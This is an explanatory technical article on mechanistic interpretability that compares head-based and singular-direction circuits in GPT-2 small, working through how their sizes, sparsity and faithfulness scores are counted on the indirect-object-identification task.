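# Comparing subspace circuits with component circuits: size, faithfulness and description length

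## What is the difference between a component circuit and a subspace circuit?

A circuit is a part of a trained neural network that researchers consider responsible for a particular behaviour. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs. Most circuits published for language models are component circuits, which are made of whole components, the attention heads and MLP layers that designers build the network from. More recently, several groups have studied subspace circuits, which are made of single directions, or small bundles of directions, inside or between these components.

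A component circuit and a subspace circuit can describe the same behaviour in the same model. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced how the language model GPT-2 small picks the right name to end a sentence, and found a circuit of 26 attention heads. Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, studied the same task and kept about 9 percent of the directions inside the model's components, a few thousand in all. Both circuits reproduce much of what the full model does. It is hard to tell from those two numbers which circuit explains the behaviour better, because a head is much larger than a direction. A fair comparison has to settle what counts as one piece, how closely each circuit matches the model, and how long a description each one needs.

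### The parts of GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token position a vector of 768 numbers. The vectors pass through 12 layers. Every layer has 12 attention heads, which makes 144 in the whole model, followed by one MLP layer (a multilayer perceptron), and each of these components adds its output to the running vector instead of overwriting it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running sum the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, layer normalisation, it is at every depth simply

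```
residual stream = embeddings + outputs of all earlier heads
                             + outputs of all earlier MLP layers
```

A head in layer 9 can therefore read what a head in layer 3 wrote to the residual stream, unchanged by the layers in between.

The stream has 768 coordinates, but no single coordinate has a particular meaning. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that rotating all the axes, and every weight matrix to match, would produce a model that behaves identically. Anyone who describes directions in the stream therefore has to explain where those directions came from, which isn't necessary for heads and MLP layers.

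An attention head moves information from one token position to another, and two separate matrices govern the move. The QK matrix (for query and key) sets where the head attends. For a position i and an earlier position j, the head computes

```
score(i, j) = x_i^T W_QK x_j / 8
```

where x_i and x_j are the stream vectors at the two positions and 8 is the square root of 64, the head's internal width. A softmax function then turns the scores for position i into weights that add up to one. The OV matrix (output and value) sets what the head copies: the head multiplies each x_j by W_OV, averages the results using those weights, and adds the average to the stream at position i. An MLP layer never looks across positions. It expands the vector at one position to 3,072 neurons, applies a nonlinear function to each neuron, and projects the result back to 768 numbers.

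### Nodes, edges and ablation

One can draw the computation as a graph whose nodes are its parts and whose edges are the vectors that flow between them. Wang and colleagues define a circuit as a subgraph responsible for some behaviour. An edge can lead from any node to any later one, not only to the next layer, because every output stays in the running sum. The definition leaves the choice of node open. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, allow either components or features, meaning structures in the activations that stand for some concept. Heads and MLP blocks remain the common choice, according to *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). Subspace circuits return in this respect to an older idea, since Chris Olah and colleagues defined circuits over meaningful directions in 2020. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the attention heads they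 use as nodes are coarser than these directions.

Researchers test a circuit by ablating (replacing) the computation outside it and checking whether the behaviour survives. The simplest replacement is to set an output to zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, perhaps because later components use the average output roughly as a constant. They used mean ablation instead, replacing each head's output with its average over prompts that have the same grammar but three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but keeps the information about sentence structure. Researchers can also insert the activation from a single counterfactual prompt that differs minimally from the original but calls for a different answer.

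For a component, ablation swaps out a whole output vector. For a direction d (of length one) it swaps out only the part of a vector that lies along d:

```
x_new = x - (d·x) d + (d·x') d
```

where x' is the replacement activation. The rest of the vector stays as it was. That is the practical difference between the two kinds of circuit, and everything else about the comparison follows from it.

### The task and its 26 heads

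Most of this literature uses the same example, indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Across 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher raw score than the wrong one 99.3 percent of the time. The average gap between the two scores, called the logit difference, was 3.56. A person could solve the task by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice, and writing down the one that remains. Wang and colleagues found heads that do roughly this. The table labels each head by layer and number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

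| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" and write its position |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | At the second "John", attend to the token after the first one, and so signal the same repetition |
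| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | At the last token, collect the signal and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Attend to names and lower their score |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Take over when the name movers are ablated |

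The S stands for the subject, here John. The name movers copy the name, and the S-inhibition heads control them by writing into the name movers' queries, the part of the attention score computed from the attending position. When the researchers ablated all three name movers, the logit difference unexpectedly fell by only 5 percent, because backup heads that had contributed little until then began to copy the name.

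Wang and colleagues never ablated the MLP layers when testing this circuit. Removing any single MLP layer after the first did little harm in their trials, but removing all of them at once left the model unable to do the task. The 26 heads were therefore tested with all 12 MLP layers intact, whereas Ahmad and colleagues also have to select directions in the MLP layers for their circuit.

### A head as a sum of 64 terms

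To break a component into directions one needs a rule for choosing them, and the usual rule is the singular value decomposition (SVD). It rewrites any matrix W as a sum:

```
W = s_1 u_1 v_1^T + s_2 u_2 v_2^T + ...
```

Each term is a matrix of rank 1. It reads how far the input extends along one direction, v_i, multiplies that number by the singular value s_i, and writes the result along another direction, u_i. All the v_i are of length one and perpendicular to each other, and so are all the u_i. (Papers that write activations as rows, such as that of Ahmad and colleagues, exchange the roles of u and v.) A small matrix shows the split:

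```
| 4  0 |     | 2  2 |     |  2  -2 |
| 3  5 |  =  | 4  4 |  +  | -1   1 |
```

The first term on the right reads along (1, 1) and writes along (1, 2), with a singular value of about 6.3. The second reads along (1, −1) and writes along (2, −1), with a singular value of about 3.2. Given the input (1, −1), the full matrix returns (4, −2), which comes entirely from the second term. Given (1, 1), it returns (4, 8), which comes entirely from the first. Deleting the second term therefore removes the response to (1, −1) and leaves the response to (1, 1) unchanged. Singular directions are attractive as units because, at least within a single matrix, we can remove one without disturbing the others.

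A head's OV matrix is 768 by 768 but has only 64 terms, because the head compresses the stream vector to 64 numbers (the value) before expanding it back to 768, and the expansion can't restore what the compression lost. The matrix therefore has rank 64 at most, and the other 704 singular values are zero. The same limit applies to the QK matrix, which passes through the same narrow width, as Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) note in *Talking Heads*. Each QK term pairs one direction at the attending position with one direction at the attended position and adds their product to the score.

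Ahmad and colleagues also fold the bias terms into the matrices. This leaves QK with 64 terms but gives OV 65, because the output bias is added after the bottleneck. MLP layers have no bottleneck, so their input and output matrices each keep a full set of about 768 terms. The SVD can split either matrix but not the whole layer, because there is a nonlinear function between them.

### Three kinds of subspace circuit

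Papers that speak of directions or subspaces do rather different things with them, and it helps to keep three designs apart.

One design keeps selected directions inside each component. Ahmad and colleagues take the SVD of every QK, OV and MLP matrix in GPT-2 small and multiply each term by a mask, a number between 0 and 1. With the model's own weights frozen, they train the masks to be as small as possible while keeping the masked model's predictions close to the original ones. In the OV and MLP matrices, activations from a corrupted prompt replace whatever a mask removes. Training removes most of the directions in the components and leaves a list of the rest, each belonging to a particular head or MLP layer.

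A second design leaves the heads whole and uses subspaces as the edges between them. Merullo and colleagues measured how strongly the OV matrix of an early head feeds into a later head using Elhage and colleagues' composition score, which multiplies the two weight matrices and compares the size of the product with the sizes of the factors. When they scored whole matrices, pairs of heads known to interact scored no higher than random pairs. They found a signal when they scored single SVD terms instead. One term of S-inhibition head 8.6 scored five standard deviations above that head's average with name mover 9.9. On this account, the edge between the two heads is a single direction in a 768-dimensional residual stream.

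Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, draw edges from a model as it runs on a prompt, instead of from the weights alone. They split a head's attention score into rank-1 terms and find that 20 or fewer terms, often two or three, account for the score. They then look for the earlier heads that wrote into the directions of those terms. The edges can therefore differ between prompts.

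The third design drops the component boundaries and learns the subspaces instead of computing them with SVD. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) explains that SVD handles one matrix at a time, while a mechanism may span several layers, and that SVD cannot separate mechanisms in superposition, which are packed into overlapping directions because there are more of them than dimensions. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) write each weight matrix of a small four-layer language model as a sum of rank-1 pieces, possibly more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. They train the pieces so that few of them matter on any given input and the others can be removed in any combination. In the attention layers, the pieces typically span several heads.

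Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, decompose the residual stream rather than the weights. They learn a rotation of its axes and divide the rotated coordinates into groups, each of which defines a subspace. They choose the rotation so that every activation has a close neighbour within each group, because if a group holds a single variable, such as the previous token, its activations should cluster by that variable's value. They propose building circuits from these subspaces as a next step, so for now the subspaces are only candidate nodes.

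### Why go finer, and why not

The main argument for finer units is that one head may do several jobs, and the best evidence for it comes from the head circuit itself. Wang and colleagues suspected that the S-inhibition heads pass on two things, the identity of the repeated name and its position. They replaced the output of these heads with their output on altered prompts, where one signal was changed and the other left intact. The normal logit difference was 3.55. With a random name but the right position it fell to 2.45. With the right name but the wrong position it fell to −0.99, so that the model now preferred "John". Reversing both gave −3.16. A simple sum fits all the results with an average error of 7 percent of the normal value:

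```
logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal
```

Here each signal is 1 when intact and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when the name is random. A component circuit lists these heads as nodes but cannot record that they carry two signals, or that one is more than twice as strong as the other. Merullo and colleagues later located a position signal within head 8.10. They replaced the head's output with points along the line that one of its SVD terms writes to. By moving along that line, they could control whether the name mover avoided the first or the second name.

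Ahmad and colleagues claim that one QK direction in name mover 9.6 responds to the first token of any sequence, another separates people from actions (names average +3.52, words such as "went" and "gave" −4.44), and a third responds to names in general. I find all three plausible, but the evidence is weaker than for the S-inhibition heads.

 

The labels are based on which tokens score high along each direction, and Ahmad and colleagues list the causal role of the individual directions among their open questions. *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) provides similar evidence from a controlled case. In small attention-only models trained with a single head per layer, extra directions slightly raised accuracy by reducing attention to irrelevant tokens. A search over whole heads would miss these directions.

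Heads can also be too small a unit. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one head in layer 1 looks like a textbook previous-token head. But when they removed a single learned piece of the query weights, attention to recent tokens dropped in every head of that layer that had attended to them strongly, so several heads shared the function. This counts against component circuits, and equally against any subspace circuit that defines its directions separately for each head.

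Coarse units, however, have some advantages. Everyone who studies GPT-2 small finds the same 156 components, made up of 144 heads and 12 MLP layers. Ablating one means replacing one output, and nobody has to train anything first. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, gives this as a reason to map a model through its own heads and neurons, because without a learned dictionary there is no reconstruction error. A masked circuit, by contrast, depends on the training prompts, on how heavily the training penalises large masks, and on the cut-off below which a direction counts as absent (0.01 for Ahmad and colleagues). It also depends on the SVD having found the right directions, an assumption that Ahmad and colleagues say has no formal justification.

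Component circuits use coarse units, which are easy to name but hard to interpret. Huang and Hahn observe that a component circuit shows which heads communicate but not what they communicate, and that testing each guess about the content requires specially designed counterfactual prompts. The short list of nodes also understates the circuit's size, because each head includes 64 QK directions and 65 OV directions, whether or not the task uses them.

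## How can circuits made of different units be counted on one scale?

Wang and colleagues kept 18 percent of the attention heads in GPT-2 small, and Ahmad and colleagues kept about 9 percent of its singular directions. These percentages are shares of different totals, and the second includes directions in the MLP layers, which the head circuit does not list. Comparing the two sizes requires a common unit, a common total and a rule for converting each circuit into that unit. Papers differ on all of these. Figures below without a named source were calculated for this report from the dimensions of GPT-2 small.

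### What each count makes look small

The table gives the size of one head and one MLP layer in five units. "Neurons" are the 64 internal values of each head, plus the 3,072 hidden values and 768 outputs of each MLP layer. The weight counts exclude biases and embeddings.

| Unit | Total in GPT-2 small | One head | One MLP layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | 156 | 1 | 1 |
| Outgoing edge | 32,491 | 2 to 409 | 1 to 408 |
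| Neuron | 55,296 | 64 | 3,840 |
| Singular direction | 37,020 | 129 | 1,537 |
| Weight | 84,934,656 | 196,608 | 4,718,592 |

An MLP layer is the same size as one attention head if we count components, but it equals about 12 heads if we count singular directions, 24 if we count weights and 60 if we count neurons. The choice of unit therefore largely determines how much leaving out MLP layers reduces a circuit's measured size.

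Counting components makes a circuit with a few large parts look small. In the extreme case, treating the whole network as a single component gives a circuit of size one that explains nothing.

Edge counts have the opposite bias, because a circuit can include almost every component and still have few edges. The total of 32,491 edges comes from *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024). One can reproduce it by treating the embeddings as a source and the output as a destination, and by giving each head separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) compares four automatic methods on the IOI task. The results show how much the ranking depends on the unit. Edge attribution patching uses gradients to estimate how much each edge matters. Edge Pruning learns a mask over the edges, and DiscoGP learns masks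 over both edges and individual weights. The paper's own method, node pruning, learns masks over nodes of every size, from whole blocks to neurons.

| Method | Edges kept | Heads kept (of 144) | MLP layers kept (of 12) | MLP hidden neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiscoGP | 1.5% | 59 | 12 | 100% |
| Edge attribution patching | 3.3% | 116 | 12 | 100% |
| Edge Pruning | 5.2% | 82 | 12 | 100% |
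| Node pruning | 6.3% | 34 | 6 | 26% |

Node pruning gives the largest circuit by edges and the smallest by everything else. Edge attribution patching comes second by edges although it keeps four heads in five. (Its circuit also got none of the test prompts right, so its size matters little.)

Neuron counts depend on the choice of axes. In the hidden layer of an MLP, the axes are meaningful because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The axes inside an attention head are arbitrary, because one can multiply the value matrix by any invertible 64-by-64 matrix and the output matrix by its inverse, and the head will compute the same thing with different neurons. Haider and colleagues keep 299 of the 768 attention neurons in layer 0, a count that partly reflects the coordinates that training happened to produce.

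Singular directions avoid this problem, since the weight matrix fixes them (apart from signs and ties). Their weakness is the cut-off, because Ahmad and colleagues count every direction with a mask above 0.01 as one. A direction with a mask of 0.02 would therefore count as much as each of the three they interpret in name mover 9.6, whose masks are 0.53, 0.64 and 0.97. The training penalty, however, applies to the sum of the masks, so training doesn't minimise quite the same quantity that they report as size.

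Total rank is the sum of the dimensions of all the subspaces a circuit keeps. For singular directions within one matrix, it equals the number of directions. It is more useful for learned subspaces, because a five-dimensional subspace counts as five whatever basis is used. But adding ranks across components can count the same direction more than once. The 144 heads have 9,360 OV directions in total, while the residual stream has only 768 dimensions, so the heads must share dimensions. Circuits of equal rank can also need descriptions of different lengths, because a singular direction is chosen from a list of 64 while a learned one may point anywhere, and only a count in bits reflects this difference.

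Percentages are also less reliable for learned decompositions. Bushnaq and colleagues allow more rank-1 pieces than a matrix has rows or columns, so the total is partly the researchers' choice. Adding pieces that no input uses would raise the sparsity without changing the circuit, so the absolute number of active pieces is the safer figure for such a decomposition.

Counting weights suits neither component circuits nor subspace circuits well, even though every network has weights. DiscoGP removes individual weights, but on the IOI task it leaves every hidden MLP neuron in place. Haider and colleagues explain that a neuron stays active until all of its incoming connections are removed. Weight counts suit subspace circuits even less, because deleting half the singular directions of an OV matrix generally sets none of its entries to zero, so the count doesn't fall. Storing each direction separately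 instead takes about 1,537 numbers for an OV term (768 to read, 768 to write and one singular value) and about 3,841 for a term of an MLP input matrix, which writes to 3,072 neurons.

### The weighted edge count

The most serious attempt at a common scale comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB), which Aaron Mueller and colleagues released in 2025 to compare circuit-finding methods. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, used it in an open competition and set out its size measure, the weighted edge count:

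```
|C| = sum over edges (u, v) in C of  |N_u ∩ N_C| / |N_u|
```

Here u is the component an edge leaves, and v is the component it enters. N_u is the set of neurons in u, and N_C is the set of neurons in the circuit, where "neuron" means any single dimension of a hidden vector. An edge counts as 1 if the circuit keeps all of its source's dimensions, and as a quarter if it keeps a quarter of them. Dividing the sum by the number of possible edges gives a percentage.

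Take a small circuit in which S-inhibition head 8.6 feeds the queries of the name movers 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, and each name mover writes to the output. It has six edges. If the circuit keeps all four heads whole, the count is 6. If it keeps only 192 of the 768 output dimensions of head 8.6, the three edges leaving that head count as a quarter each:

```
|C| = 3 × 192/768 + 3 × 1 = 3.75
```

Out of 32,491 edges, that is about 0.012 percent.

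Now suppose the circuit keeps one singular direction of head 8.6, as Merullo and colleagues propose for its link to 9.9. Arad and colleagues note that the size of N_u is typically the width of the residual stream, 768, so on a literal reading the direction counts as 1/768 of an edge. But head 8.6 can write in only 64 independent directions (65 with the bias folded in). A circuit that kept all 64 would leave the head intact and should count as one edge, yet it would score 64/768, or a twelfth. Dividing by the rank instead counts one direction as 1/64 and the whole head as 1, so the literal reading makes subspace circuits look 12 times smaller than they are.

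A third answer is possible because the count also depends on the basis. The vector that a singular direction writes generally has a nonzero value in all 768 coordinates of the stream. A researcher who can only keep or drop whole coordinates must keep all of them to preserve that vector, so the edge counts as 1. The same direction can thus count as 1, 1/64 or 1/768 of an edge, depending on the axes and the denominator. Rotating the axes of the residual stream leaves the model's behaviour unchanged, so the difference comes from how the edge is counted. A weighted edge count for a subspace circuit needs to come with its basis and denominator, and for singular directions the right denominator is the rank.

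The formula also depends only on the source of an edge. If name mover 9.9 uses two of its 64 QK directions to read what head 8.6 wrote, the edge counts the same as if name mover 9.9 used all 64. QK matrices hold 9,216 of the 37,020 directions that Ahmad and colleagues can mask, and masking them would change the weighted edge count only where a head lost all of its QK directions. Multiplying the share of the source by the share that the receiver reads would fix this, but it would require agreement on a second denominator.

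### From nodes to edges and back

MIB also has a rule for circuits that list nodes without edges: including a node means including all of its outgoing edges. The number of those edges depends heavily on depth, because an early component can feed many later ones. In GPT-2 small a head in layer l has

```
2 + 37 × (11 − l)
```

outgoing edges. The 2 stands for the MLP layer that follows it and for the output. The 37 stands for the inputs in each later layer, which are three for each of 12 heads plus one for the MLP. A head in layer 0 therefore has 409 edges, one in layer 9 has 76, and one in layer 11 has 2.

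This has odd consequences at small sizes. The shared task asked for circuits at nine sizes, from 0.1 to 50 percent of the model. One percent of GPT-2 small is about 325 edges. That is too few for the outgoing edges of a single head in layer 0, but it covers those of all 12 heads in layer 11 and seven more in layer 10. Within the IOI circuit, the three duplicate-token heads have 1,116 outgoing edges and the three name movers have 191. The duplicate-token heads have about six times as many because they sit earlier in the network, not because spotting the repeated name is six times as complicated as copying the answer.

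Haider and colleagues instead convert nodes to edges by assuming that the surviving nodes are all connected to one another and leaving out edges that lead to removed nodes. For the 26 heads plus the embeddings and the output, this gives 990 edges, or 3.0 percent of the total. The MIB rule gives 4,086 edges, or 12.6 percent, for the same heads and embeddings. Adding all 12 MLP layers raises the count to 1,770 edges (5.4 percent) under the Haider rule and 6,540 edges (20.1 percent) under the MIB rule. Both rules are reasonable, but their counts differ about fourfold, which is more than most of the differences that papers report between methods.

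Both rules overstate the number of connections. In the circuit that Wang and colleagues describe, the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers through their queries, so a pair such as 8.6 and 9.9 needs one edge, but both rules count three. Haider and colleagues tested their assumption by pruning edges after pruning nodes. On the IOI task, more than half of the assumed edges were unnecessary, since pruning cut the share of edges kept from 6.6 to 2.9 percent while accuracy fell only from 98.4 to 96.1 percent.

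Converting edges to nodes penalizes edge-based circuits even more. Haider and colleagues treat a node as removed only if no edge enters or leaves it, and an attention head as present if its value input survives. A head with one surviving connection therefore counts as a whole head. This partly explains why edge attribution patching keeps 3.3 percent of the edges but 116 heads. The conversion is valid because the method does use those heads, but it can't distinguish a head responsible for most of the circuit's effect from one that contributes through a single weak connection.

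Making directions the nodes would change the totals again. When heads are the nodes, an earlier head can have at most three edges to a later one. If each singular term were a node, the earlier head's 65 OV terms could feed 64 query directions, 64 key directions and 65 value directions in the later head, for 12,545 possible edges. A circuit that kept 0.1 percent of these would have 12 or 13 edges between the two heads, more than the graph of heads allows. Percentages of edges therefore shouldn't be compared between graphs with different nodes, even for the same model.

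### Relative and full sparsity

Ahmad and colleagues report two sparsity figures for each task, and the difference between them matters more than their names suggest. Both start from the number of directions whose mask exceeds the cut-off:

```
relative sparsity = 1 − (directions kept / trainable directions)
full sparsity     = 1 − (directions kept / all matrix dimensions)
```

For the IOI task they give 91.32 percent relative and 98.66 percent full sparsity. They do not print either denominator, but one can rebuild both from the matrix sizes. A trainable direction is one with a nonzero singular value. The larger total counts the shorter side of every matrix, including all the singular values that are zero. (The extra row in most of these matrices, 769 instead of 768, holds the bias.)

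| Matrix | Number | Trainable directions each | Matrix dimensions each |
|---|---|---|---|
| QK | 144 | 64 | 769 |
| OV | 144 | 65 | 768 |
| MLP input | 12 | 769 | 769 |
| MLP output | 12 | 768 | 768 |
| **Total** | | **37,020** | **239,772** |

For the IOI task, a relative sparsity of 91.32 percent leaves 8.68 percent of 37,020, or about 3,213 directions. That is 1.34 percent of 239,772, which gives the reported full sparsity of 98.66 percent. The same calculation matches the paper to the second decimal for the other two tasks. In the greater-than task, where the model has to complete a date with a later year, a relative sparsity of 95.21 percent means about 1,773 directions and a full sparsity of 99.26 percent. For choosing between "he" and "she" after a name, 96.81 percent means about 1,181 directions and 99.51 percent. The appendix describes the total of 239,772 as covering the OV projections,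 but those alone would give 97.1 percent for the IOI task, so the total must include all four kinds of matrix.

Full sparsity turns out to be a poor measure of a circuit. If the masks kept every trainable direction, and so removed nothing at all, the full sparsity would already be

```
1 − 37,020 / 239,772 = 84.6 percent
```

The missing 202,752 dimensions all belong to attention heads, whose narrow internal width makes the corresponding singular values zero before any pruning. Counting them as pruned credits the method with a reduction that comes from GPT-2's architecture. The relative figure is the one to use because it is 0 for the whole model and 100 for an empty circuit.

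### The 26 heads in singular directions

With the denominator settled, the head circuit converts easily. A component circuit keeps every QK and OV direction of its heads:

```
26 × (64 + 65) = 3,354 directions
```

Ahmad and colleagues kept about 3,213 directions, 141 fewer than the 26 heads contain, which is a difference of little more than one head. On their scale, the 26 heads would score 90.9 percent relative sparsity and 98.6 percent full sparsity, compared with 91.3 and 98.7 percent for their own circuit. By this count, their search through individual directions produced a circuit of practically the same size as the one Wang and colleagues had assembled from whole heads three years earlier.

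However, that comparison leaves out the MLP layers, which makes the head circuit look smaller than it was. Wang and colleagues tested 26 heads together with 12 complete MLP layers. Those layers add 12 × 1,537 = 18,444 directions and bring the total to 21,798, which is 58.9 percent of the trainable directions. The subspace circuit is almost seven times smaller than that total.

The MLP layers make a large difference in most other units as well:

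| Unit | 26 heads | 26 heads and 12 MLP layers |
|---|---|---|
| Components | 17% | 24% |
| Neurons | 3% | 86% |
| Singular directions | 9% | 59% |
| Weights | 6% | 73% |

The larger total matches the experiment better, since the circuit's score depended on MLP layers that were running normally. It is still an upper bound, because Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers in to study attention and did not show that the task needs all of them. The node-pruned circuit of Haider and colleagues performs the same task with six of the 12 layers and about a quarter of the hidden neurons, though with a different set of heads. The task probably needs far fewer than 21,798 directions, but it certainly needs more than 3,354, because the model fails without its later MLP layers.

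A cleaner test would compare only the attention parts of the two circuits, counting the QK and OV directions that the masks keep. Ahmad and colleagues publish pictures of the masks for each kind of matrix but only one overall percentage, so the split of the 3,213 directions between attention heads and MLP layers is unknown. The subspace circuit uses about half as many attention directions as the head circuit if half of the 3,213 belong to MLP layers, and about as many if nearly all belong to heads. These sizes don't measure how well either circuit reproduces the model's behaviour.

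### Positions, prompts and tasks

The percentage also depends on whether token positions are counted. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as 1.1 percent of all pairs of a head and a token position, because each head matters at one particular place in the sentence. With 26 heads at one position each, that figure implies prompts of about 16 tokens. Counted without positions, the circuit is 18 percent of all heads. Doubling the prompt length with irrelevant words would halve the 1.1 percent figure but leave the 18 percent figure unchanged.

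Whether a circuit is counted per position or over the whole model can change which circuit is smaller. The masks of Ahmad and colleagues apply to weight matrices, so a direction that survives does so at every position. Over 16 positions, their 3,213 directions become 51,408 pairs of a direction and a position. The 26 heads, each active in one place, make 3,354 such pairs. With MLP layers set aside, the head circuit is therefore 15 times smaller than the subspace circuit by this count, though it is slightly larger by the whole-model count. Both counts are correct, but they differ because only the head circuit specifies where each part acts. A fair comparison either includes positions for both circuits or leaves them out of both.

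Counts for single prompts are smaller still, for a different reason. Franco and Crovella often need only two or three singular terms, but these explain one attention score on one prompt, whereas a circuit for the whole task has to work on all prompts. Suppose a head uses three of its 64 QK terms on each of 100 prompts. The task needs only three terms if they are the same on every prompt, but it may need all 64 if they vary. The average per prompt is three in both cases, so it doesn't determine the size of the task circuit. To measure that size, a researcher has to report the number of distinct terms used across all prompts, or the number that recur in some stated share of them.

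The union has its own drawback, because the same edge can help the right answer on some prompts and hurt it on others from the same task. Nikankin and colleagues found this in a shared-task entry described by Arad and colleagues. They resampled the training data and dropped edges whose effect kept changing sign. This gives a smaller and more stable task circuit, but it also removes connections that may be essential on particular prompts.

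Papers can also define the same task differently. Wang and colleagues generated IOI sentences from 15 templates, and Haider and colleagues used 30. A circuit that has to cover more kinds of sentence may need more parts. The sizes of circuits for different tasks cannot simply be added, because the circuits may share directions. The three circuits of Ahmad and colleagues have about 3,213, 1,773 and 1,181 directions. A single circuit for all three tasks would need about 3,213 directions if the largest set contains the other two, and about 6,167 if the sets have nothing in common.

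## How are faithfulness and completeness measured for each kind?

Researchers can make a circuit smaller by letting it work less well, so its size needs to be reported with a score for how well it works. Faithfulness describes how the model behaves after researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. Completeness describes how it behaves after they ablate the circuit itself, or parts of it. Both scores depend on how researchers measure the behaviour, which values replace the ablated activations, and how much of each activation they replace, which is where heads and subspaces differ most.

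### Scores as differences

Wang and colleagues let F(M) stand for the full model's average logit difference on the IOI task, and F(C) for the average when they ablate every head outside the circuit C. Their two measures are

```
faithfulness   = |F(M) − F(C)|
incompleteness = |F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|    for every subset K of C
```

where "\ K" means "with the heads in K ablated as well". In both cases 0 is best. For the 26 heads the first measure is 0.46, or 13 percent of the model's 3.56, which is why papers often quote the circuit as 87 percent faithful.

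Researchers also measure completeness because a faithful circuit can leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose a model contains two identical sub-circuits in parallel, and either one is enough to produce the answer. A circuit that includes only the first is perfectly faithful. But if a researcher ablates the first sub-circuit, nothing remains of that circuit, while the full model still produces the answer through the second.

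Testing every subset of 26 heads would take about 67 million comparisons, so Wang and colleagues tested only some of them. Incompleteness scores were small when they removed random subsets or one class of heads at a time. A greedy search, which added heads to K one by one to maximize the score, found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87 percent of the original logit difference. The circuit is faithful on average but far from complete in the worst case. The highest-scoring subsets mixed heads from several classes, and nobody has explained them.

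A smaller circuit in the same paper shows that a faithful circuit can be incomplete. It has 13 heads and leaves out the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference is within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than that of the 26-head circuit, perhaps because it lacks the two negative name movers, which lower the right answer's logit. Tests on random subsets and whole classes of heads were enough to show that it was incomplete, but both circuits did about equally badly under the greedy search.

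The subset test is harder for subspace circuits. Ahmad and colleagues kept roughly 3,213 directions, so the number of subsets has 968 digits, and there are no named classes of directions to remove together. Testing every subset is possible only for very small circuits, such as one with 13 edges, which has 8,192 subsets. In *Circuit Condensation*, Senthil Kumar (2026) trained small add-on weights that concentrate a behaviour in fewer edges, and could then check every subset of edges in each of 19 circuits to see whether a smaller circuit would be enough.

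### Scores as ratios

A difference of 0.46 means something only to a reader who knows that the model scores 3.56. Later papers therefore divide by the range between the full model and the empty circuit, written ∅, in which every available unit is ablated. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give both ratios:

```
faithfulness = ( m(C)     − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )
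completeness = ( m(M \ C) − m(∅) ) / ( m(M) − m(∅) )
```

Here m is any measure of the behaviour, usually the logit difference. The best faithfulness is 1, and the best completeness is 0 because removing a complete circuit should leave none of the behaviour.

Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.5 and the empty circuit 0.5. The circuit alone reaches 2.9, and the model without the circuit still reaches 0.8. Then

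```
faithfulness = (2.9 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.80
completeness = (0.8 − 0.5) / (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.10
```

Without the baseline, the same circuit's faithfulness would be 2.9 / 3.5, or 0.83. The baseline matters more when the replacement activations come from a counterfactual prompt with the two names swapped. The empty circuit then scores the wrong name above the right one by about the same margin as the full model scores the right name above the wrong one, so m(∅) is about −3.5. A circuit that reached 2.9 under that ablation would have a faithfulness of 6.4 / 7.0, or 0.91.

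The completeness ratio takes little compute because it tests a single case. Its numerator is a signed version of Wang and colleagues' incompleteness score, with K set to the whole circuit. This detects the two parallel sub-circuits but can miss backups that depend on the circuit. Ablating all 13 heads of the smaller IOI circuit deprives the backup name movers of the signal from the S-inhibition heads, so they probably fail too and the circuit looks complete. Ablating only the three name movers lets the backups take over in the full model, but leaves the 13-head circuit with no head to copy the name.

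Researchers who report only faithfulness can also get a good ratio from the wrong units. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) compared a circuit of attention heads with a set of heads that its method had rated near zero in importance. In Llama-3B, keeping only the near-zero heads preserved the most accuracy for several languages. Removing them did much less damage than removing the circuit, which suggests that the first result came from redundancy or from removing heads that interfered.

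### The whole distribution and exact match

The logit difference compares two tokens and ignores all the others. KL divergence compares the full set of next-token probabilities:

```
KL = sum over tokens t of  p_M(t) × ln( p_M(t) / p_C(t) )
```

The KL divergence is 0 when the circuit and the model agree completely, and it has no upper limit. Suppose the model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.50, "John" 0.10 and everything else 0.40, while a circuit gives them 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94. "Mary" is five times as likely as "John" in both, so the logit difference is the same. But the KL divergence, treating "everything else" as one token, is 1.04, because the circuit gives the two names much less probability than the model does.

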